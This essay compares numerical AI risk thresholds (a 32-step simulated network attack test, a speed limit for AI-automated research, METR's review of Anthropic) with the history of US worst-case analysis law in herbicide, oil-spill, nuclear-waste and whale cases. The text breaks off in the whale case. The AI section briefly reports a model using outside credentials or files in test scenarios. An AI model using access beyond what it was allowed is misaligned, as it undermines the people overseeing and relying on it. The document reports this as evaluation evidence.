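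The proposed capability threshold is based on a test in which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Extra safeguards would apply once a model completed the whole attack at least some of the time with a fixed computing budget. No model had done so before 2026. In April of that year, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

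The dollar calculation does not explain why the threshold is set at this point. For a model that never completes the attack, the same method still gives about $49.9 billion in added harm, because most of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other simple crimes. On both sides of the threshold, the estimate is about fifty times the reference level or more. The paper accepts that its threshold would stand even if the harm estimates changed. The expected-harm model is more useful for working out how much protection a release would need.

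To avoid acting on a single lucky run, the paper would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero before this threshold is triggered. But the lower end of the interval it chose is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%, so a single lucky run would still trigger the threshold. A regulator that wanted to guard against flukes would have to set a higher minimum for the lower end.

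### Which inputs matter most

In the ransomware model, the chance of success has the widest range of the four factors. If the factors were independent and lognormal, the squares of their widths on a logarithmic scale would add. With recovery cost as a proxy for total cost, this gives a combined range of about 200-fold, which matches the simulation. By this rough calculation, the chance of success accounts for about 45% of the variance and the number of gangs for 27%.

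That result differs from what Murray and colleagues found when they compared their human experts, who disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. The two findings probably differ because no step can have a success rate above 100%, which limits disagreement about any single step, while the uncertainty in nine steps compounds. Across all nine models, the researchers found that no single factor explained most of the uncertainty, so better data on ransom payments alone, for instance, would not narrow the final range by much.

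The harmonised-threshold calculation is most sensitive to assumptions about access. It puts the added harm at $67.9 billion if access is public and $0.32 billion if access is limited to vetted customers, a more than 200-fold difference. The reduction depends on how well identity checks, monitoring and other safeguards keep attackers out, and the paper describes its values for these as uncited assumptions. Murray and colleagues leave safeguards out of their models and assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities.

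The $500 billion baseline is also uncertain. Its confidence interval is tenfold, and every dollar figure in the calculation scales with it. A large disagreement about AI ability has a smaller effect. The paper gives two estimates of the success rate for attacks on large companies, 60% from the network test and 8.4% from multiplying the steps, but using the lower one would reduce the total only from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion.

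Better defences could offset part of the harm, but the paper sets this effect to zero. If defenders' use of AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from simple crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The estimate for public access stays above the $1 billion limit under each of these changes taken alone. It is much less certain that vetted access falls below the limit. At the top of the baseline's confidence interval, the estimate for vetted access is $0.63 billion, so safeguards would only have to leak about 60% more than assumed to push it over.

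### A speed limit for automated AI research

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a different measure for AI systems that automate AI research, the rate at which AI is improving, because assessors can observe it. Such systems could speed up the arrival of other dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control, but they have no single route to harm whose steps can be assigned probabilities and multiplied, and no historical precedent to supply a baseline.

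The proposed threshold is progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend, for at least three months. The rate of progress is the difference between the scores of a company's latest leading model and an earlier one on a broad index of AI ability, divided by the time between the two models. Mythos Preview scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 about 134 days earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Two older Claude models give a baseline of 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times faster, well below the threshold.

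Whether a company crosses a threshold can depend on the multiple and period chosen. Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at double the usual rate of progress, where AI plausibly caused much of the increase. The paper shows that progress at five times the usual rate for three months adds twelve extra months' worth of progress, the same as double the usual rate for a year. But a company that sustained 2.7 times the usual rate for a year would stay below the paper's threshold while exceeding Anthropic's.

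This measure avoids guessing at the harm from something that has never happened, but it doesn't show how large that harm might be. It also works only in hindsight, since a model has to exist before anyone can score it. Faster progress could come from more computing power instead of automated research, but the paper argues that a sharp acceleration would deserve attention whatever the cause, because it would leave society less time to prepare for every other risk.

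### What developers publish instead

Developers mostly report test results and then rate the risk in words. Help Net Security reported that in November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. In a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. These percentages are useful for comparing models, but they measure behaviour in a test. Rating the risk as low also requires judging how often similar situations arise in real use and how much damage would follow.

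Assessments of biological weapons risk also depend on judgement. Anthropic's policy calls for a "compelling argument" that a model does not significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. In the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, the company said it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even the lower of its two thresholds. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its "High" level for biological risk but applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. This caution may well be sensible, but outsiders still can't tell how likely the company thinks the harm is.

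The speed of AI research is one area where an outside body has checked a developer's account. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Later that month Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

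METR could challenge Anthropic's account because it had the internal data and a quantity to estimate. But the public has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. If regulators required a risk number but the evidence behind it stayed secret, the public would have to take much of that on trust too.

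### Harms that nobody has imagined

One objection to all such figures is that they leave out dangers nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues concede that their method cannot handle an entirely new kind of attack. It also has trouble with known kinds that do not yet happen, such as an amateur hacker attacking the control systems of a uranium plant, because it multiplies the baseline number of attackers, which is zero, by the increase due to AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

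Omitting even one route within a familiar scenario can distort a risk estimate. Suppose an attacker could obtain a pathogen in two independent ways, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 19%, so a model that includes only one gives about half the true figure.

Defenders of numerical estimates usually reply that a verbal rating leaves out the same dangers and doesn't show what it includes. A published model lets critics find specific mistakes, whereas a rating of "low" gives them no comparable detail to dispute. Readers can see, for example, that the harmonised-threshold paper's two estimates of one success rate differ sevenfold, and that the ransomware model ties ransom payments to a test of hacking puzzles.

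This reply is convincing for a published risk model but much weaker for a single number. Reporting only "$103 million a year" would hide the choice of scenario, the simulated experts and the 200-fold range as thoroughly as writing "moderate". The EU Code accepts either form, but it at least requires companies to explain their reasoning to the regulator.

An explicit model can also make weak assumptions look better supported than they are. Experts may agree on every step of an attack and still reject the way the model combines them. If AI made ransomware more profitable, probably more gangs would take it up and victims would spend more on defence. The ransomware model has no direct link between profits and the number of gangs, and it holds defences fixed. Experts asked directly for the total loss could account for such reactions, but it would be harder to see why they disagreed.

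Even a good model of the risk from biological weapons would be hard to check. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that sophisticated modern attacks have a base rate of practically zero, so there is no record of how often attackers try or succeed, or how many people they kill. The paper describes the stages of an attack but does not calculate expected deaths. It still needs expert estimates, especially for acquiring, preparing and delivering a pathogen, where practical skill matters more than information. Researchers can collect these estimates but cannot test them against past attacks.

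Omitting dangers from a risk model weakens a finding that an AI model is safe more than a finding that it is too risky. If the included scenarios already add up to more than the ceiling, further dangers can only strengthen the case for acting, provided the risk model has not exaggerated the harm or ignored better defences. A total below the ceiling, which a developer would need in order to release its AI model, is much weaker evidence because the missing scenarios might push the total over the ceiling.

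## What happened when US law required agencies to analyse the worst case?

In 1978 the US government introduced a rule to solve the problem of the missing scenario for environmental damage. When a federal agency could not find out how much harm a project might do, it had to describe the worst that could happen and indicate how likely that was. Over the next few years, courts used the rule to send back permits for a supertanker port and to stop herbicide spraying in Oregon forests. The office that wrote the rule repealed it in 1986.

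### A rule for missing information

The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, including issuing permits for private projects. The Act requires agencies to investigate and disclose the damage, but an agency that has done so honestly may still go ahead. It also set up the Council on Environmental Quality, a small office under the President, to oversee the process.

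The Act has no rule for what an agency should do when it cannot predict the damage. Courts developed one during the 1970s, which they called the rule of reason. In a 1973 case against the Atomic Energy Commission, judges in Washington held that an agency need not "foresee the unforeseeable", but could not avoid forecasting by dismissing every question about the future as crystal-ball gazing.

In 1977 President Carter told the Council to issue binding regulations, which would replace its advisory guidelines. Section 1502.22 of the new regulations, issued in November 1978, dealt with missing information. The Federal Register (1986), the government's official journal, reprints the text, which set out a sequence of duties:

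1. The agency always had to disclose that information was missing.
2. If the information was essential to a reasoned choice and the cost of getting it was not exorbitant, the agency had to get it.
3. If the cost was exorbitant, or if the information was important and nobody knew how to get it, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm.
4. If the agency then went ahead, it had to describe the worst case in the impact statement and give "an indication" of how probable or improbable it was.

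Worst-case analysis was therefore a last resort, and an agency could avoid it by doing the research. In 1985 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, excused an agency from the analysis because the agency already had the information it needed.

The Council added the words about probability after people who commented on the draft worried that the rule would put too much emphasis on remote possibilities. It wanted agencies to also discuss how improbable the worst case was. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the agency had to supply one complete line of the risk list, with a scenario, its likelihood and the damage. But the "indication" of likelihood could be a phrase instead of a number, and the rule set no probability below which an agency could ignore a scenario.

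Under guidance from 1981, agencies also had to describe a range of events, from an unlikely catastrophe to milder, more probable harms. The Council gave the example of a cooling-water plant that might suck in young fish. If nobody knew how many, the agency had to consider the possible loss of the whole fishery.

### A supertanker in Galveston Bay

An appeals court first interpreted the rule in a dispute over an oil port. In 1980 the Army Corps of Engineers, which licenses dredging and construction in US waters, granted permits for a terminal inside Galveston Bay, Texas, that would take supertankers of up to 320,000 deadweight tons. Tankers already made more than 2,000 trips a year through the Bay, but they averaged 50,000 tons. The Bay was a nursery for the fish that 98% of the state's commercial fishing industry depended on. The Sierra Club and four other plaintiffs sued.

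The Corps' impact statement included a probability analysis of oil spills, which found that larger ships would mean fewer trips and that a major spill would become no more likely. It also modelled how oil would spread, but only for an average spill and only for the first 24 hours, the longest period that the science could support. From this the Corps concluded that any substantial spill might do severe local damage but would have a minor effect on the Bay. It had left out the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo. The Corps had drawn a conclusion about every spill from a calculation about the average one, which is the error that critics of point estimates worry about.

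The trial court noticed that the model could not support the conclusion, yet it upheld the statement. It regarded a worst-case analysis as guesswork and wanted the Sierra Club to show a method that would give accurate results. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), Judge Gee wrote for the Fifth Circuit that this demand would make the rule meaningless, since the rule applied only where accurate information was unavailable. The Corps could extend its projection past 24 hours from what was known about the Bay's tides and currents. This projection needed a factual basis but did not have to meet the scientific standard that applied to the rest of the statement.

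The court allowed the Corps to issue the permits only after rewriting the statement to include the worst case. Gee pointed out that the conditions for applying the rule did not mention remoteness. The Corps could give an unlikely disaster less weight in its decision, but it still had to include it in the statement.

A footnote allowed the Corps to ignore "phantasmagoria" that had no firm basis in evidence, as well as disasters that the project would not make significantly more likely. The Justice Department later quoted this passage in its Supreme Court brief in *Clark v. Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays, Inc.*

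The rule suited the Galveston case unusually well because the ship's size limited how large the spill could be, and everyone agreed that a total loss could happen. The Sierra Club's witnesses had also shown how to build a useful scenario from existing data. The public had no description of what the Bay might look like after the accident that worried people most, and the analysis would have provided one.

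### Herbicides with no proven safe dose

The herbicide cases had none of these advantages. The Bureau of Land Management, which runs much of the federal land in the West, sprayed forests near Medford, Oregon, every year to kill plants that competed with timber. Its 1978 impact statement covered a ten-year programme and 14 herbicides, but it discussed the human health effects of only one, Silvex, whose use the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later suspended. For the rest, the Bureau said it knew of no adverse effects. One of its own experts then acknowledged that scientists were unsure whether 2,4-D, which the Bureau was still spraying, caused cancer.

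A trial judge stopped the spraying until the Bureau had analysed the worst case, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in December 1983. The Bureau argued that it should have to analyse only reasonably probable harms. Judge Wright (1983), in *Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays, Inc. v. Clark*, answered that the rule required analysis of both the worst case and its probability, so an agency could not omit the worst case merely because it believed the probability was low. He also rejected the argument that EPA approval of the chemicals made the analysis unnecessary.

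Wright acknowledged that the Oregon case differed from Galveston. The parties in Galveston could name the disaster and agreed that it was improbable, while in Oregon nobody knew whether any harm would occur. He held that the possibility that no dose was safe, or only a very low one, was enough to require the analysis.

After losing in the trial court, the Bureau wrote a worst-case analysis for another district, around Eugene. It lost again in the Ninth Circuit's *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984). The Bureau admitted that nobody had proved any dose safe, but its worst case assumed that harm stopped below some level of exposure, which ruled out what people feared most. It argued that the alternative was pure guesswork, because no credible data showed that even the smallest doses could cause cancer. The judges called this argument "specious" in light of the evidence from the plaintiffs'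 experts. They required an analysis that assumed the herbicides were unsafe and considered a range of outcomes. They also gave the public at least 45 days to comment, instead of the Bureau's five.

The same ruling covered the US Forest Service. Soon after it began spraying in 1979, people in Oregon's Five Rivers Valley reported miscarriages, birth defects and other illnesses. The Forest Service did no research into these reports, relied on EPA's approval of the chemicals, and concluded that further spraying would have no significant effect. The Ninth Circuit held that the Forest Service had to do its own research if adequate data did not exist and the cost was not exorbitant. The trial judge had banned only aerial spraying in limited areas, but the Ninth Circuit extended the ban to both agencies' entire programmes until they complied.

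The opinion gives "even one chance out of 10,000" of a catastrophe as an example of how remote a risk an agency now had to cover. That is not remote by the standards of the UK nuclear regulator, which treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. The larger difficulty was that no one could calculate such a probability for the herbicides. To leave out cancer, an agency would in practice have had to show that the herbicides could not cause it, and toxicologists can rarely show that about a chemical at low doses.

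In March 1984 Judge James Burns stopped all herbicide spraying in the Forest Service region that covers Oregon and Washington, and on the Bureau's land in Oregon, until the agencies had completed a worst-case analysis. A year later, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Oregon Envtl. Council v. Kunzman* (1985), a federal court in Oregon rejected the Department of Agriculture's plan for spraying against gypsy moths because its worst-case analysis was so technical that it broke a separate rule requiring clear writing.

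Agencies could eventually satisfy the courts. In April 1988 the Ninth Circuit accepted the Bureau's worst-case analysis for a weed-control programme in five north-western states (*Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides v. Lyng*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1988). The ruling came more than four years after Burns's injunction and almost two years after the Council repealed the rule.

### The proposal to require a minimum probability

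The Council had begun to back away from the worst-case requirement before the Ninth Circuit ruled. In August 1983 it published draft guidance under which an agency would consider a worst case only if the harm was first found probable enough to be "reasonably foreseeable".

Nicholas Yost, who had led the drafting of the 1978 regulations as the Council's general counsel, thought this would defeat the purpose of the rule, which was to address disasters that were unlikely but possible. Yost (1983) argued in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* that nobody in their right mind would build a nuclear plant with a 60% chance of melting down within ten years, and no special analysis would be necessary. He wrote that people keep nuclear plants out of the middle of San Francisco because of what could happen there, however improbable.

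Yost separated two meanings of "remote". Noise on an uninhabited island is remote because it hardly matters to anyone, and an agency can sensibly ignore it. A catastrophe can be remote because it is improbable, but it still matters a great deal. He thought the draft guidance confused the two, and pointed out that under it the Corps would not have had to analyse the Galveston spill.

His best evidence came from nuclear regulation. US regulators had long treated the most severe class of reactor accident, Class 9, as too improbable to occur. After one occurred at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to require environmental reviews to consider such accidents. The episode shows how a rule that requires analysis only above a minimum probability can fail. The agency that wants to approve a project also estimates whether an accident is likely enough to examine, and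 if its estimate is too low, it skips the analysis that might have revealed the error.

Yost also denied that the rule was a burden. In 1981 agencies filed 1,033 impact statements, including drafts and supplements, for fewer than 500 projects. Only a small share of these raised the worst-case question. Plaintiffs filed 114 lawsuits under the Act that year, and courts had published fewer than five decisions about worst-case analysis since 1979. These figures show that the duty rarely applied. They are weaker evidence about how much of a burden it was, because a single ruling could stop work across two states, and Burns issued his injunction after Yost had written.

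The Council received objections from both sides and withdrew the draft guidance in early 1984. Some commenters had agreed with the draft, while others feared it would weaken the analysis of unlikely but severe harms.

### The critics' case

The government made its fullest case against the courts' reading of the rule in November 1984, when the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to review the Medford decision. The department objected that the Ninth Circuit had dropped a condition in the rule's text, which required the missing information to be "essential to a reasoned choice". It did not object to worst-case analysis itself. Information about a harm too improbable to affect the choice could not meet that condition. Without the condition, the department argued, agencies would have to analyse every long-range effect that they could not prove impossible.

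The department also denied that Galveston was a precedent. It argued that the Sierra Club had shown that a large spill was a real possibility and would probably do serious damage, while the Oregon plaintiffs had shown only that people would come into contact with herbicides, not that the herbicides would harm them. It said the Bureau had considered the few studies that suggested harm and found that they lacked scientific credibility.

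The underlying concern was that staff who write about far-fetched disasters have less time for probable ones, so extra analysis can make a decision worse. That is a serious objection, and even the Oregon plaintiffs conceded that the law did not require an agency to discuss frivolous possibilities. But it fits the herbicide cases poorly, because it was not far-fetched to ask whether a chemical sprayed near people's homes might cause cancer. The Bureau's own expert had expressed doubt about 2,4-D, and the Bureau's first impact statement had discussed the health effects of only one of 14 herbicides.

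The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the Ninth Circuit's reading stood and critics turned back to the Council.

### The repeal and the four-part duty

In December 1984 the Council asked the public five questions about missing information, including how far an agency should have to speculate. Most of the 161 respondents reported problems with worst-case analysis but accepted that agencies should still address possible harms even when information was missing. In its August 1985 proposal (Federal Register, 1985), the Council said it was concerned that the rule had led courts to push agencies beyond the rule of reason.

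The proposal drew 184 comments, including 81 from business and industry, 39 from private citizens, 30 from public interest groups and 15 from federal agencies. Most commenters supported the general approach, but business supplied 44% of the comments, so the count is a poor guide to wider public opinion. In response to some of the opponents, the Council restored a duty the proposal had loosened, which required agencies to obtain essential information unless the cost was exorbitant. It also removed a phrase that would have let agencies decide "in their judgment" which information was important.

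The final rule of April 1986 abolished worst-case analysis. The Council still supported the aims of the old rule but considered its method unproductive and liable to "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". In its place, an agency that could not obtain information about a reasonably foreseeable harm had to include four things in its impact statement:

1. a statement that the information was incomplete or unavailable;
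2. an explanation of why it mattered;
3. a summary of the credible scientific evidence;
4. the agency's own evaluation of the harm, using methods that scientists generally accept.

The summary had to cover responsible opposing views, so an agency could not pick only the studies that suited it. The new rule also defined "reasonably foreseeable" to include low-probability catastrophes, provided that the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and not based on pure conjecture. The 1983 draft, by contrast, had used the same words as a test of probability.

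| | 1978 rule | 1983 draft guidance | 1986 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main content | Worst-case analysis | Worst-case analysis | Summary of evidence and evaluation of harm |
| Limit on remote harms | None in the text | A minimum probability | Credible evidence, no pure conjecture, rule of reason |
| Statement of probability | Required | Required | Optional |
| Weighing the need for the project against the risk | In the impact statement | In the impact statement | After the impact statement |

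Some commenters wanted the Council to require agencies to state how probable each harm was. The Council's officials had spent years on the problem of unknown harms, and they refused. They did encourage agencies to include probabilities that were relatively reliable and would help readers keep the analysis in perspective. They also refused to prescribe a method such as quantitative risk assessment, because agencies faced too many kinds of uncertainty and any method they chose might soon be out of date.

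Critics told the Council that the change would weaken environmental protection. The Council replied in the Federal Register that the new approach was less sensational but more careful and professional, and that agencies reluctant to discuss severe harms could not use it to avoid doing so. Yet the change gave agencies more control. A court could previously check whether an agency had described the worst case, but under the new rule the agency first judged which evidence was credible, and courts usually defer to agencies on scientific questions.

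### Was the format at fault?

The rule exposed important gaps. The public learned that the Corps had based its reassurance about Galveston Bay on one day of an average spill, and that two agencies were spraying chemicals without knowing a safe dose. The agencies had not volunteered to investigate these questions. The three opinions describe agencies that had to stop or rewrite their work, but none describes an agency that changed its plans because of what a worst-case analysis contained. The evidence that the rule improved disclosure is therefore much better than the evidence that it improved decisions.

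Most of the trouble arose because the rule didn't limit how remote a worst case could be, but a minimum probability would have been the wrong limit. Suppose an agency plans to spray a forest with a herbicide. It thinks there is a 95% chance that the herbicide is harmless at the doses people receive, and a 5% chance that it gives cancer to 1 in 1,000 of them. If 10,000 people live near the forest, the expected number of cancers is 0.5, while the worst case is about ten. A rule confined to probable harms would let the agency leave cancer out. The mean of 0.5 doesn't help much either, because one theory of how the chemical works predicts no cancers and the other predicts about ten. Readers need to know that there are two theories and why the agency doubts the second.

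A better test is whether credible science supports the second theory. Outsiders can dispute that by producing studies, whereas an agency's private estimate of 5% is hard to challenge. Under the 1986 rule, the Bureau would still have had to report scientists' doubts about 2,4-D, but it could also have explained why it thought the chemical was probably safe. Gee had already suggested a similar limit in a 1983 footnote. If the Council had added it to the 1978 rule, it might have kept worst-case analysis and avoided much of the conflict.

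The format was still partly to blame. Asking for "the" worst case assumes that there is one, which was true of a tanker with a fixed cargo but not of a chemical with unknown effects. It also let the agency choose the assumptions that defined the worst case, and the Bureau chose one under which there was no problem. The judges noticed this only because the plaintiffs had hired experts. A company required to report its worst case to a regulator could do the same, and this would be harder to detect if the company filed only the final figure.

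The repeal created a different weakness. The old rule kept unlikely disasters in proportion by requiring agencies to state their probability. The Council made that statement optional, so an agency could now describe a catastrophe without indicating whether the chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The Council reasonably argued that many such figures would be unreliable, but a rough range with an explanation would have been more informative than no estimate.

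Newer laws in California, New York and Illinois set a threshold similar to the one from 1983. They define catastrophic risk from AI as "foreseeable and material", and the developer is the first to judge which dangers qualify. None of the three laws includes the sentence that the Council added in 1986 to cover catastrophes that are unlikely but supported by credible evidence.

### Robertson v. Methow Valley

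For a time after the repeal, the Ninth Circuit kept requiring worst-case analyses. It reasoned that the 1978 rule had only written down what earlier court decisions already required. If the duty came from the Act itself, the Council could not abolish it. Gee and Wright had both described the rule as restating earlier decisions, although Gee had also called it an innovation.

The question reached the Supreme Court in a case about a ski resort. The Forest Service wanted to permit the resort in Washington state's Okanogan National Forest, near the migration route and winter range of a large herd of mule deer. The state's game department warned that development might cut the herd by more than half. The Forest Service estimated a possible loss of 15%. It included the state's view in its impact statement, however, and stressed that the effects of private building nearby were hard to predict. The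 Ninth Circuit held that if the agency could not get better information, it had to analyse the worst case. The government appealed, and the Justice Department's *Brief for the Petitioners* argued that the Act did not require a worst-case analysis or a complete plan for reducing the damage.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the government. It found that earlier decisions had required agencies to describe environmental effects despite substantial uncertainty, but had not required them to analyse a worst case. The Council on Environmental Quality had introduced that requirement itself and was free to withdraw it. The Court deferred to the new rule, even though it reversed the old one, because the Council had acted after considerable criticism and had given a good reason for the change. The Council's reason was that the new rule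 would direct attention to the harms that mattered most to the public and the decision, instead of "overemphasizing highly speculative harms".

The ruling settled what the Act requires, but it is weak evidence that worst-case analysis had distorted decisions. The Court accepted the Council's explanation and did not examine any project in which officials had chosen poorly because they were preoccupied with a remote disaster. The deer dispute suggests that the two methods can overlap. A reader of the impact statement could see both the 15% estimate and the state's figure of more than half, which was already close to a worst case.

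### The Deepwater Horizon blowout

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and seriously injuring 17. Oil flowed from BP's well for almost three months. It was the kind of disaster Yost had in mind, improbable for any single well but catastrophic, and it revived interest in the rule. The law professor Victor Flatt argued in 2011 that worst-case analysis should return. Houck (2010) argued in *Worst Case and the Deepwater Horizon Blowout* that three existing laws should have led officials to anticipate the accident and prepare for it.

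Restoring the 1978 rule would not by itself have produced a worst-case analysis for this well. The rule applied to impact statements, and the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had approved BP's exploration plan under an exemption from detailed environmental review. The exemption was the more basic problem for the well, because it meant nobody had to write an impact statement. The rule could have mattered earlier, in the impact statements that cover whole areas of the Gulf before the government leases them.

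A different law, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, does require companies to plan for the largest spill they could cause. The national commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon blowout found that BP's regional plan contained three worst-case scenarios, from about 28,000 to 250,000 barrels. It also found that the plan used identical language for the effects on the shore in all three, although the largest spill was about nine times the smallest. BP had supplied the numbers without working out what damage they implied. This is probably the clearest warning in this history about relying on a required figure.

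The Council did not bring back the 1978 rule, but from 2011 the successors to the Minerals Management Service added an analysis of a catastrophic blowout to their impact statements for leasing in the Gulf, which the 1986 rule had always permitted. After Deepwater Horizon, officials could hardly dismiss such a blowout as conjecture, but that evidence came only with the accident. A credible-evidence test works least well for harms that have never happened, which is where a worst-case rule is most useful.

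### After the Council withdrew its regulations

The four-part duty remained in force, with a new section number and small changes, until 2025. After President Trump revoked Carter's 1977 order directing the Council to issue regulations under the Act, the Council published a rule in February 2025 removing them all, effective 11 April. Federal agencies now follow their own procedures, so the government no longer has a single binding rule on what to do when information about a severe harm is missing.

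The Act still applies, and under *Robertson* it still does not require a worst-case analysis. Congress narrowed the text in 2023. The Act now requires agencies to describe "reasonably foreseeable" environmental effects, the phrase that Yost had attacked forty years earlier. It does not include the Council's old definition of that phrase, which covered unlikely catastrophes. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference when they review impact statements, which makes rulings like those in the herbicide cases less likely.

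## Will courts accept a risk number that hides doubt or leans towards caution?

After *Robertson*, US agencies no longer had to describe the worst case, but they still had to put figures on harms they did not fully understand. An agency can do this by leaving its doubts out of the figure or by choosing a pessimistic value. Federal courts have ruled on both approaches. In 1983 the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume that buried nuclear waste would release no radiation. In 2023 an appeals court threw out an estimate of whale deaths because officials had resolved their doubts in the whales' favour.

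### A zero in every reactor licence

The environmental effects of a nuclear plant include those of producing its fuel and disposing of its waste. In 1974 the NRC's predecessor decided to calculate these effects once, for all plants. Its Table S-3 listed the resources used and the pollution released in supplying a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor for a year. The entries included 11.4 billion gallons of water, 4,400 tonnes of sulphur oxides and 400,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of krypton-85 gas. Every new plant's impact statement had to use the table, and licensing boards could not reopen its figures.

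The dispute was about the table's line for the most dangerous long-lived waste, which by 1977 listed 11 million curies per reactor each year with the note "Buried at Federal Repository". The note meant that nothing would escape after the repository closed. The waste stays toxic for at least 250,000 years, and the repository did not exist. The government had planned to build one in a salt mine by the mid-1970s but had put it off.

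The NRC acknowledged that it might not find a suitable site and that a repository might not work as expected. It kept these doubts out of the table because it saw no advantage in having every licensing board weigh them again. It said it had relied on the most probable outcome. The table's zero was therefore the most likely release, but it could not have been the mean unless a leak was impossible. Suppose a repository has a 90% chance of holding perfectly and a 10% chance of leaking 1% of its contents. The most likely release is zero, but the average is 0.1% of the contents, or 11,000 curies for each year that a reactor runs, ignoring radioactive decay.

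The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had been trying since 1971 to make the regulator consider waste when it licensed plants. It won in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982). Judge Bazelon wrote that the regulator's figure of zero release, if it was a finding of fact, was plainly wrong. Government geologists had testified to the technical doubts, and a federal review had concluded that nobody could guarantee zero release. An agency could leave out a harm only if there was no significant risk of it, and finding the harm unlikely was not enough. Otherwise, an agency could avoid disclosing any uncertain harm by declaring that it would not happen.

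Bazelon thought the zero was more probably a way to divide the work, with the NRC considering the risk of a leak so that the licensing boards did not have to. He accepted that the NRC could assess waste once for all plants, and even weigh its harms against benefits that all plants shared. But someone then had to take the doubts into account. The NRC had not found them insignificant or shown that something else outweighed them, and its rule stopped them from affecting any licence.

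### Why the Supreme Court restored the zero

All eight participating justices disagreed with Bazelon. Writing for the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983), Justice O'Connor accepted his principle that an agency must let all significant environmental risks influence its decision, but she thought the NRC had done so when it wrote the rule. The record included more than 1,100 pages of prepared testimony, and the NRC's published explanation described the main danger, that water might enter the repository and carry the waste out. The environmental group had not disputed that the odds favoured containment. The only remaining question was whether the NRC could reasonably decide that the doubts were too small to change the outcome for any individual plant.

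O'Connor gave three reasons for saying yes. First, the table had a limited purpose, since the government would choose and test a disposal site in separate proceedings. Second, the zero was one entry in a table that exaggerated harm elsewhere. For example, the NRC had assumed that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape during the 6 to 20 years before the repository closed. Third, the NRC was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where courts should be at their most deferential.

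The second reason is the weakest. An overestimate can offset an underestimate if both are on the same scale, but the table gave releases in curies, which measure radioactivity, and did not convert them into health effects. Gases that escape in the first two decades also reach different people from waste that leaks out centuries later. The NRC's staff had better evidence for some dangers than for others. They calculated that a large enough meteor would hit a given square kilometre only once in 50 trillion years, but they had no comparable figure for the chance that the government would fail to build a repository.

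The table's limited purpose is a better argument, because every plant's waste would go to the same kind of repository and a higher figure would have counted equally against all of them. NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky called it "naive" to think that the table could change the decision for some plants and not for others. But he also wanted the agency to ask openly whether it should license any reactors before it had solved the waste problem, instead of hiding its answer behind a table. A standard figure can be harmless in each decision even if it keeps regulators from considering the most important question in any of them.

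McChesney (1983) wrote in *Vermont Yankee Revisited* that the ruling removed legal doubt about some 90 licences and construction permits. She found it troubling that the NRC could treat such large uncertainties so briefly, but concluded that the Court could hardly have ruled otherwise without taking over the agency's decision. The National Environmental Policy Act required agencies to consider uncertainty but did not say how much weight to give it. McChesney suggested that a rewritten statute might require agencies to treat uncertainty more thoroughly where the possible harm was greater.

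### How two known deaths became 46

The whale case arose under the Endangered Species Act, which requires a federal agency to ensure that its actions are "not likely to jeopardize" a protected species and to use the best scientific data available. The National Marine Fisheries Service licenses the lobster fishery in federal waters and also judges the fishery's effect on whales. The North Atlantic right whale population peaked at almost 500 in 2011 and had fallen to about 368 by the time of the case. Most of the deaths come from ship strikes or entanglement in fishing gear.

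The number of deaths caused by the US fishery was very uncertain. From 2010 to 2018 there were only two deaths or serious injuries from entanglement that the Service could trace to the United States. It could not trace most entanglements to any country, and it believed that people found fewer than half of the whales that died. To fill the gap, it reasoned in several steps, which Ginsburg (2023), in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, sets out:

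1. It inferred that entanglement caused an unusually large share of the unseen deaths, because a whale weakened by fishing gear may sink.
2. It assigned half of the deaths of unknown origin, and half of the undocumented deaths, to US fisheries.
3. It concluded that the federal lobster and Jonah crab fisheries killed about 46 whales a decade.
4. It projected the population over fifty years, using worst-case values where the data were uncertain.

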